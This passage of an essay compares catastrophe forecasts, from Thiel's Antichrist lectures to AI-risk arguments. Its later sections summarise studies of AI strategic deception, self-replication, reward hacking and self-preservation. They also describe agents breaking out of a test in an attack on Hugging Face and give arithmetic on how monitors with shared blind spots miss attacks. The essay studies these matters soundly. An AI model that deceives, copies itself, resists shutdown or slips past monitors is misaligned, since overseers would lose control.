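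In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Farrow objects to the choice Thiel and Wolfe pose between Antichrist and Armageddon. Farrow argues that in the Bible, Armageddon is both the Antichrist's doing and his fate, so the two come together. Thiel and Wolfe say a Christian should choose neither and hope for new miracles and technologies. This leaves it unclear what kind of forecast they are making. If the prophecy guarantees the fifth link, no technology can prevent it. If people can prevent it, the forecast is conditional, and scripture gives no probability for it.

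Past attempts to apply the prophecies also have a poor record. Thiel and Wolfe themselves list earlier suspects, including Nero, Muhammad, several popes, Peter the Great, Napoleon, Hitler and Franklin Roosevelt. Their second essay, which Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) translates at length, adds Hans Küng, a liberal Catholic theologian who died without ever becoming a ruler. They infer that Pope Benedict XVI suspected Küng, partly because Benedict enjoyed the detail in Solovyov's story that the Antichrist has an honorary doctorate from Tübingen, where Küng taught.

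People who look for an Antichrist usually find a suspect, so finding another is very weak evidence that the end is near. Suppose interpreters would find a convincing suspect in every century if the end were near, and in 95% of centuries if it were not. Finding one today would multiply the odds that the end is near by only 1.05. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, shows how easy the search is by pointing out that Thiel has the extreme wealth, influence and surveillance technology that people expect of the Antichrist.

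Thiel avoids adding to the list of failures by not naming anyone. Someone who heard him in Nashville wrote that he seemed to be hedging his bets (*Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise*, VisuNews, 2026). In *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, Motycka complained that Thiel had talked for about six hours without identifying the Antichrist.

### When a warning counts as a sign

Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that Thiel described Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel considers such people unwitting helpers of the Antichrist. Sincerity is therefore no defence, and Lichtenberg objects that this closes the debate, because nobody could then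 propose a rule for AI in good faith.

Thiel's argument also reverses a conditional probability. He argues that if the Antichrist came, he would talk about Armageddon. To treat such talk as a sign, Thiel needs the converse, that if people talk about Armageddon, the Antichrist is probably coming. Nearly every bank robber comes in through the front door, but most people who come in that way are customers. Yudkowsky would warn about AI whether the danger was real, he was honestly mistaken, or a tyrant was going to exploit his warnings. Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons and AI are dangerous, so he has to expect honest warnings too.

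Thiel also treats silence as a sign. In the second essay, which National Catholic Reporter dates to 13 July 2026, he writes that nobody else talks about the Antichrist, and that earlier Christians would have taken this as evidence that the Antichrist was about to arrive. Farrow calls the claim about silence untrue. The Catholic site Word on Fire had already remarked that the topic had gone mainstream, with major newspapers discussing Thiel's views. If silence is evidence that the Antichrist is about to arrive, this discussion must be evidence against it, including Thiel's own lectures.

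In the Hoover interview, Thiel gives a more practical version of the argument: we should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because nobody is worried about the Antichrist. Neglect can be a good reason to spend an extra hour on a problem, since the easy work may still be undone. But it doesn't make the problem more likely to be real, because people also rarely worry about dangers that don't exist.

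The role Thiel gives the United States makes his thesis even harder to test. Paul mentions a restrainer, or *katechon*, that holds the Antichrist back. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife notes that Paul never says what it is. Thiel told his San Francisco audience that America is the natural candidate for both the restrainer and the Antichrist. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the country to leave the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. A follower of Thiel could see this as the restrainer at work, and if a later president rejoined both, the same follower could see the one-world state advancing.

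Part of the thesis can still be proved wrong. *Reason* reports that Thiel fears an Antichrist-like system will arise this century, so if the world is still divided into independent countries in 2101, it will be clear that it didn't. Before then, Thiel could commit himself to a test by naming the treaties or institutions that would show the third link was happening, and saying what he would conclude if governments dismantled them.

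### The same fear without the prophecy

Thiel thinks the case against a world state can be made without scripture. Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025) quotes a report of his third lecture, in which he said he could give many rational reasons to oppose one, such as very high taxes and a planet turned into a prison. But without the biblical context, he said, "you will never find it scary enough". He is using the Bible partly to motivate people rather than to show that a world tyranny is likely. He is also using fear of an apocalypse to win support, the same method he expects the Antichrist to use to take power.

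Without the fifth link, the other four make an ordinary political forecast that ends in a totalitarian world government. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) gave a 5% chance that such a government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. In a post on Econlib (2008), he repeated the figure and his admission that it involved guesswork.

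A 5% risk over a thousand years, if spread evenly, would be about 0.5% a century. Thiel's event is easier to bring about because the final tyrant in the Book of Daniel rules for only three and a half years. A forecaster could reasonably give Caplan's event a low probability and a brief world dictatorship a higher one.

Caplan's evidence is the history of totalitarian states, and he noted on Econlib (2005) that the main ones didn't last. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China became freer after Mao. He asked whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky. The forum article *Stable totalitarianism* says that war, resistance and failed successions have usually ended such states. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it, and better surveillance might help it stop resistance.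 It would still need successors as ruthless as its founders, though the Kim family in North Korea has managed two successions since 1948.

This is much better evidence for the fourth link than a prophecy, but it comes from a handful of countries, none of which was a world government. We also can't infer much from Caplan's 5% about the third link alone, whether a world government will form at all. To estimate that, we would need to know how often frightened governments have handed over real power, such as control of their armies, and how often they have only signed treaties they could leave.

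Nick Bostrom starts from the same fears but worries more about what happens without global control. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions are harmless or have mixed effects, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he asks what would have happened if physicists had found an easy way to make nuclear weapons from common materials. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and making governments cooperate.

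Thiel makes Bostrom sound more certain than he is by leaving out the conditions on his argument. A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only in certain cases, such as a biological weapon that one malicious person could use to kill billions. Bostrom also writes that the reason for global control is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he discusses the dangers of control.

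The hypothesis is still hard to test. Drawing a black ball would confirm it too late to be useful, and no number of white balls could rule out a black one still in the urn. As with the strangelets, researchers can learn more by examining the conditions one at a time: how cheap a given weapon would be, how many people could make it, and whether a defence exists.

The risks Bostrom and Caplan fear belong in the same calculation. Suppose a world government would cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 2%, but had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes were equally bad and could not both happen, the total risk would fall from 10% to 7%. With a 15% chance of tyranny, it would rise to 17%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, but people who disagree about them can at least say which one they dispute.

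*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is an attempt to restate Thiel's whole case in secular terms. It argues that AI won't be very transformative, that regulating it will be harmful because stagnation leads to conflict, and that we should therefore accept more risk in exchange for growth. The first premise looks much less plausible now that AI does so much of the leading laboratories' research. Readers could check it within a few years because it was about AI rather than the beast in Revelation.

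### Motives and merits

Critics often point out who would benefit if people believed Thiel. Lichtenberg writes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Spadaro, a Jesuit priest, says that "diagnosis and interest converge", because a world of competing powers is a good market for intelligence and surveillance systems. Cesarale and Pasquinelli call the lectures a marketing cover for privatising intelligence work.

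Thiel does the same to his opponents. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that Thiel accused Obama and the pope of using AI's unpopularity to boost their own popularity, and said the pope needed a distraction from the Church's abuse scandals.

A motive is a reason to check the argument carefully, as it was with the founders of Mechanize, but it doesn't make a premise false. Motives are also easy to invent. One could argue that Palantir gains from rivalry between countries, or that a world government would be its best customer. Lichtenberg grants that the theology may be sincere, and Thiel has been interested in these ideas for decades.

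His more sympathetic readers mostly defend the political links in his argument. Lonsdale, a longtime colleague, argues in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* that the lectures deserve attention from both religious and secular people. The evangelical magazine WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* stresses the danger of a global elite that offers to protect people from AI or fossil fuels. A Christian commentator in The Washington Stand's *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026) declines to join the protesters in Rome but criticizes Thiel's theology. Even Spadaro agrees that a peace can hide injustice and that governments could use technology for total control. He objects that Thiel's remedy, faster technology and fewer rules, would make both dangers worse.

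A speaker's interests matter more when we have to take more on trust. Anyone can look up what Oppenheimer said or how long the Soviet Union lasted, so Thiel's investments are irrelevant to those points. But when he says that sanctions and tax treaties belong to an Antichrist-like system, readers have little to go on except his judgment, and he has a financial stake in the answer. Likewise, if Pope Leo's case for restraining AI is sound, it remains sound even if he was glad to change the subject.

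## Which criteria separate the cases

Thiel's chain has five links and Carlsmith's has six, and both end with humanity losing control of its own future. If only one of them deserves to be called theology, the reason must lie in how the authors support each link and what they do when new evidence arrives. The nine cases suggest six questions to ask about any such forecast:

1. Possibility: do the forecasters support each "can happen" claim with more than imagination?
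2. Steps: do they judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and give separate evidence for it?
3. Routes: do they count other routes to the disaster, and the safeguards against it?
4. Advance test: did they say beforehand what would lower their probability?
5. Revision: have they changed their estimates in both directions?
6. Doubt: do they state how uncertain the argument itself is?

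| Forecast | Possibility | Steps | Routes | Advance test | Revision | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Yes | Mixed | Mixed |
| Collider safety reviews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Mixed |
| *The Population Bomb* | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| *The Limits to Growth* | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Nuclear war estimates | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Yes |
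| Carlsmith's six premises | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Yes |
| Hubinger's 10% | No | No | No | No | No record | No |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | No | No | No |
| *AI 2027* | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Yes | Mixed |
| Thiel's lectures | Mixed | Mixed | No | No | No | Mixed |

The two books about growth have separate rows because their grades differ so much. The grades in the collider row are for the physicists who argued that the machines were safe, so the advance test there is about what would have raised the risk, such as finding that dense old stars were missing. The reactor team gets a "yes" on the advance test because anyone can use a rate per reactor-year to work out how many meltdowns to expect. *AI 2027* gets "mixed" because readers can check its dates up to 2027 but not the two calm years that follow.

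### The questions that divide the cases

The two criteria that best separate the cases are whether forecasters said in advance what would lower their estimates and whether they have revised those estimates both up and down. Hubinger, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Thiel named nothing in advance that would lower their estimates. Ehrlich, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Thiel have not revised theirs in both directions. Every other forecast rates at least "mixed" on both criteria.

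A forecast can be testable and still badly made. Ehrlich's predictions of famine met the criterion Popper cared about most, falsifiability, because everyone could see that the famines had not come. His mistake was to make the predictions with unjustified certainty.

The question about revision has a mathematical basis. The analyst who gave a 20% chance to governments relying on cooling aircraft would move to 43% if a large country dropped its emissions target, and to 11% if none did. By her own figures, there was a 28% chance that a country would drop its target. The average of her two possible future estimates is therefore

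0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% = 20%,

which is where she started. The same is true of anyone who follows the rules of probability: if one possible result would raise your estimate, another must lower it. Thiel breaks this rule when he treats both talk of Armageddon and silence about the Antichrist as signs that the Antichrist is coming.

A run of upward revisions doesn't prove bias, because if a danger is real, most of the evidence should point towards it. Carlsmith has raised his estimate once, and one revision is too few to show whether he would also lower it. The *AI 2027* team get the only "yes" because they moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and explained why.

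The other questions are more useful for finding a forecast's weak link than for telling the two kinds of forecast apart. Ehrlich passes the question about possibility because famines plainly happen, while Carlsmith gets only "mixed". The question about doubt separates little because admitting uncertainty is easy. Thiel calls his own thesis speculative and gets the same mark as the reactor team, whose error range was far too narrow according to their reviewers. The question about routes comes closer to separating the cases, but Yudkowsky and Soares get the same mark on it as the reactor team, who left out sabotage and dismissed large waves.

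Some of these marks are open to dispute. A generous reader could count Soares's ten-year deadline as an advance test, though he and Yudkowsky would still fail on revision. Hubinger's marks cover only what he published with his 10% estimate. If he had published six premises like Carlsmith's with the same estimate, nearly all his marks would be better.

### What appears on both sides

Vivid writing, frightening endings and exact numbers don't separate the cases. The collider physicists published a limit of 2 in 10^36, and Ehrlich dated an imaginary coup in Mexico to 1979. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length one of the most vivid recent catastrophe stories, which comes from an American government questionnaire. At 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, and a light wind carries radioactive caesium about ten kilometres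 to the northeast. No such attack has happened. The government is only asking insurers what they would lose if one did, so nobody would call the questionnaire a prophecy.

The questionnaire is a problem for part of the checklist that Bareis and colleagues drew from their review of 81 papers on existential risk from AI. They advise readers to watch for metaphors, images of sudden rupture and calculated probabilities. Those are reasons to read carefully, but *AI 2027* has all of them and still did better on revision than any other forecast in the table.

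The review itself is more useful than that part of the checklist. On 27 September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic publications, for work linking AI with extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. They found 233 items and removed 45 duplicates. They kept 110 of the remaining 188 after reading the abstracts, and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI and the risk, how it handled time and probability, and which material and social conditions it discussed.

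Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people. A considerable proportion tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or something similar, and tended to assume that machines would acquire these qualities without showing how. Estimates of dates and probabilities were very common, and some papers described a sudden leap that would leave people almost no time to react. Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, was one of the few authors who considered any of the chips, money and politics behind AI, and argued that growth in AI's abilities would run into physical limits.

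The finding about consciousness challenges a step that many forecasts don't need. Carlsmith's argument requires a system that plans and understands power, whether or not it feels anything, so the criticism doesn't affect it. The question about chips and money is a good one for any AI forecast, and *AI 2027* tries to answer it with figures for computing power and revenue.

The review's main weakness is that Bareis and colleagues write "many" and "a considerable proportion" without counts, so readers can't tell whether a fault appears in 15 of the papers or 60. They also covered only indexed academic work, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their search ended before *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, so the review offers little help in judging those two forecasts.

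### Grading evidence by quality and direction

Bareis and colleagues want readers to judge plausibility, but their checklist gives no way to grade it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published a procedure in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026). They picked eight properties from existing arguments about loss of control that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deceiving people strategically or copying itself to other computers, and then examined 19 studies that had tested for these properties.

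Three raters judged whether each study measured the property itself or something similar, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They answered each question with "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. They rated a study "speculative" if it received even one "insufficient". Otherwise, if most answers were "proceed with caution", they rated the property "weakly plausible" when the study had found it and "weakly implausible" when the evidence was against it. If most answers were "reasonable", the ratings were "highly plausible" and "highly implausible".

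Self-replication shows how the grades combine. One study reported that AI models could copy themselves, though it did not demonstrate the whole process. Another tested the skills a model would need and found them insufficient. The first study received a grade of "weakly plausible" and the second "weakly implausible", so the combined grade for self-replication was "speculative".

Uuk and colleagues also worked out what stricter and more lenient raters might have concluded:

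| Property | Strict | Actual | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Acting independently towards goals | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Reward hacking, persuasion, self-preservation, and pursuing the wrong goal after training | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
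| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

The procedure gives evidence against a property as much weight as evidence for it, and for situational awareness the evidence against was stronger. That is a good answer to the objection that nothing could count against these claims. The result is also more credible because it is modest. Three of the six authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in training powerful AI. The studies were also chosen partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results. Even so, no property was rated above "weakly plausible".

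"Weakly plausible" means that some evidence supports the claim but has serious limitations; it isn't a probability. Uuk and colleagues don't combine the eight grades into a probability because nobody knows how the properties work together. But they call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", which matches the strongest grades in the list. They also describe the properties as necessary contributors. If all eight are necessary, the whole can't be more plausible than its least plausible part, and they graded situational awareness "weakly implausible". If some are unnecessary, Uuk and colleagues need to specify which ones.

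The label "speculative" can also mean that two decent studies disagree, as with self-replication, or that every study is poor. Someone deciding what research to fund would want to know which.

The evidence is also old for this field, covering systems available up to mid-2025. No study earned a "reasonable" grade for whether its results hold outside the laboratory, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers could responsibly test the most dangerous abilities there. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has since supplied some of the missing evidence. An updated review would probably raise several of the grades, and the grade for situational awareness is the most likely to change.

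### Starting, spreading, passing barriers and lasting

A system could have all eight properties and still be far from ending humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) focuses on what would still have to happen. It treats a catastrophe as a sequence of failures: something goes wrong, the damage spreads, the barriers against it fail, and the loss becomes permanent. Evidence for one stage is not evidence for the next. The permanent loss can be human extinction, a collapse from which nobody can rebuild, or people's lasting loss of influence over their future.

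A short chain of events could start with the attack on Hugging Face: agents break out of a test, a later attack of the same kind disables banks and power companies, nobody can stop it, and people never regain control.

1. Starting. This has happened. Nobody needs a theory to show that such a failure can begin.
2. Spreading. The 2026 attack did not bring down banks or power companies. A forecaster would have to show which software, suppliers or networks they share and how a failure would pass between them. Mathematical models show that failures can cascade through linked networks, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that real infrastructure has backups that such models may leave out.
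3. Passing barriers. Monitors might miss the attack, or operators might be unwilling to switch off a system that hospitals depend on. Suppose monitors notice 90% of such attacks in time, and operators stop 90% of those. Then 19% get through. A second monitor that also misses 10% would reduce the misses to 1% if the two failed independently. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that both share, perhaps because they run on the same AI model, just over 5% of attacks would escape them both.
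4. Becoming permanent. There is no direct evidence for this step. A long blackout would be terrible, but people have rebuilt after terrible things. The forecaster would need to explain what would stop the survivors from repairing the grid or replacing the AI systems, and a failure to recover within five years would not prove that they never could.

By the same standard, the invented aircraft scenario is not a story about extinction, since nine tenths of humanity survive it.

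Researchers can measure parts of the third step now. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating the chance of noticing a given dangerous behaviour in time, and the chance of stopping it once somebody has noticed. They also separate disasters from permanent losses in a formula, where Q is the chance of avoiding every kind of permanent loss after a catastrophe:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

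The last term covers a gradual handover of decisions to AI that nobody can reverse. Leaving that term aside, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and Q is 95%, so the risk of permanent loss is 0.5%. A new safeguard then prevents most of the milder catastrophes. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2%, but those that remain are worse, so Q falls to 80%. The risk of permanent loss falls to 0.4%, even though each remaining catastrophe is four times as likely to cause it.

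This method is most useful for challenging the common leap from "AI could do great damage" to "AI could end humanity". Its weakness is that it is entirely conceptual. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities and no rule for how much evidence a step needs, so the method can't settle whether a sceptic is asking for too much evidence or a believer is accepting too little. Kokotajlo and Thorstad could both fill in all four steps, and their estimates could still differ by a factor of two million.

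The method also conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people can predict an outcome without knowing the path to it. Their chess comparison doesn't help with the fourth step, because that step has no equivalent to a record of past games. Asking for evidence there is fair, even if nobody can describe the path.

### Having someone else price the story

Carpenter and colleagues want to extend the Atlanta exercise to AI. One group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate community of underwriters, who set prices for insurers, would estimate each scenario's yearly probability and losses. An agency would publish the results, commission another scenario and repeat the process.

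One classification divides possible disasters into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those God alone knows. Imagining a new scenario moves a disaster from the third group to the second. Suppose underwriters give a scenario a 1 in 200 chance per year and expect it to cost $40 billion, which adds $200 million a year to expected losses. An analyst who relies on past events and has only a 25% chance of thinking of the scenario would, on average, count $50 million of that and miss the other $150 million.

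Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write the scenario and another estimate the probability of each link. None of the AI forecasts divided the work this way. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their story, estimated its dates and later graded their own predictions, but an outside group could have estimated the probability of each link before publication. Carpenter and colleagues also want scenarios to include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster, which makes the writers think about safeguards.

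The underwriters that Carpenter and colleagues propose would have no real losses to check their estimates against. In the basic model, errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, so bad guesses make the total less precise without biasing it. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that anxious estimates could exaggerate the risk, perhaps enough to make a regulator ban a technology. They think this is more likely when few scenarios have gone through the process, and they hope that underwriters who didn't write a scenario will judge it more calmly.

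People who didn't write a scenario can still overrate it, as the analysts in the Istanbul experiment did with the story about Poland. Insurers who have paid thousands of fire claims may resist a good story about a fire, but they have no such experience with AI takeovers. The total would also still leave out disasters that nobody has imagined.

The agency could at least measure how much the stories distort the estimates by repeating the Istanbul design. It would give half of the underwriters the full scenario and the other half only a one-line description of the final disaster. If the first group gives a higher probability, the story has inflated their estimate.
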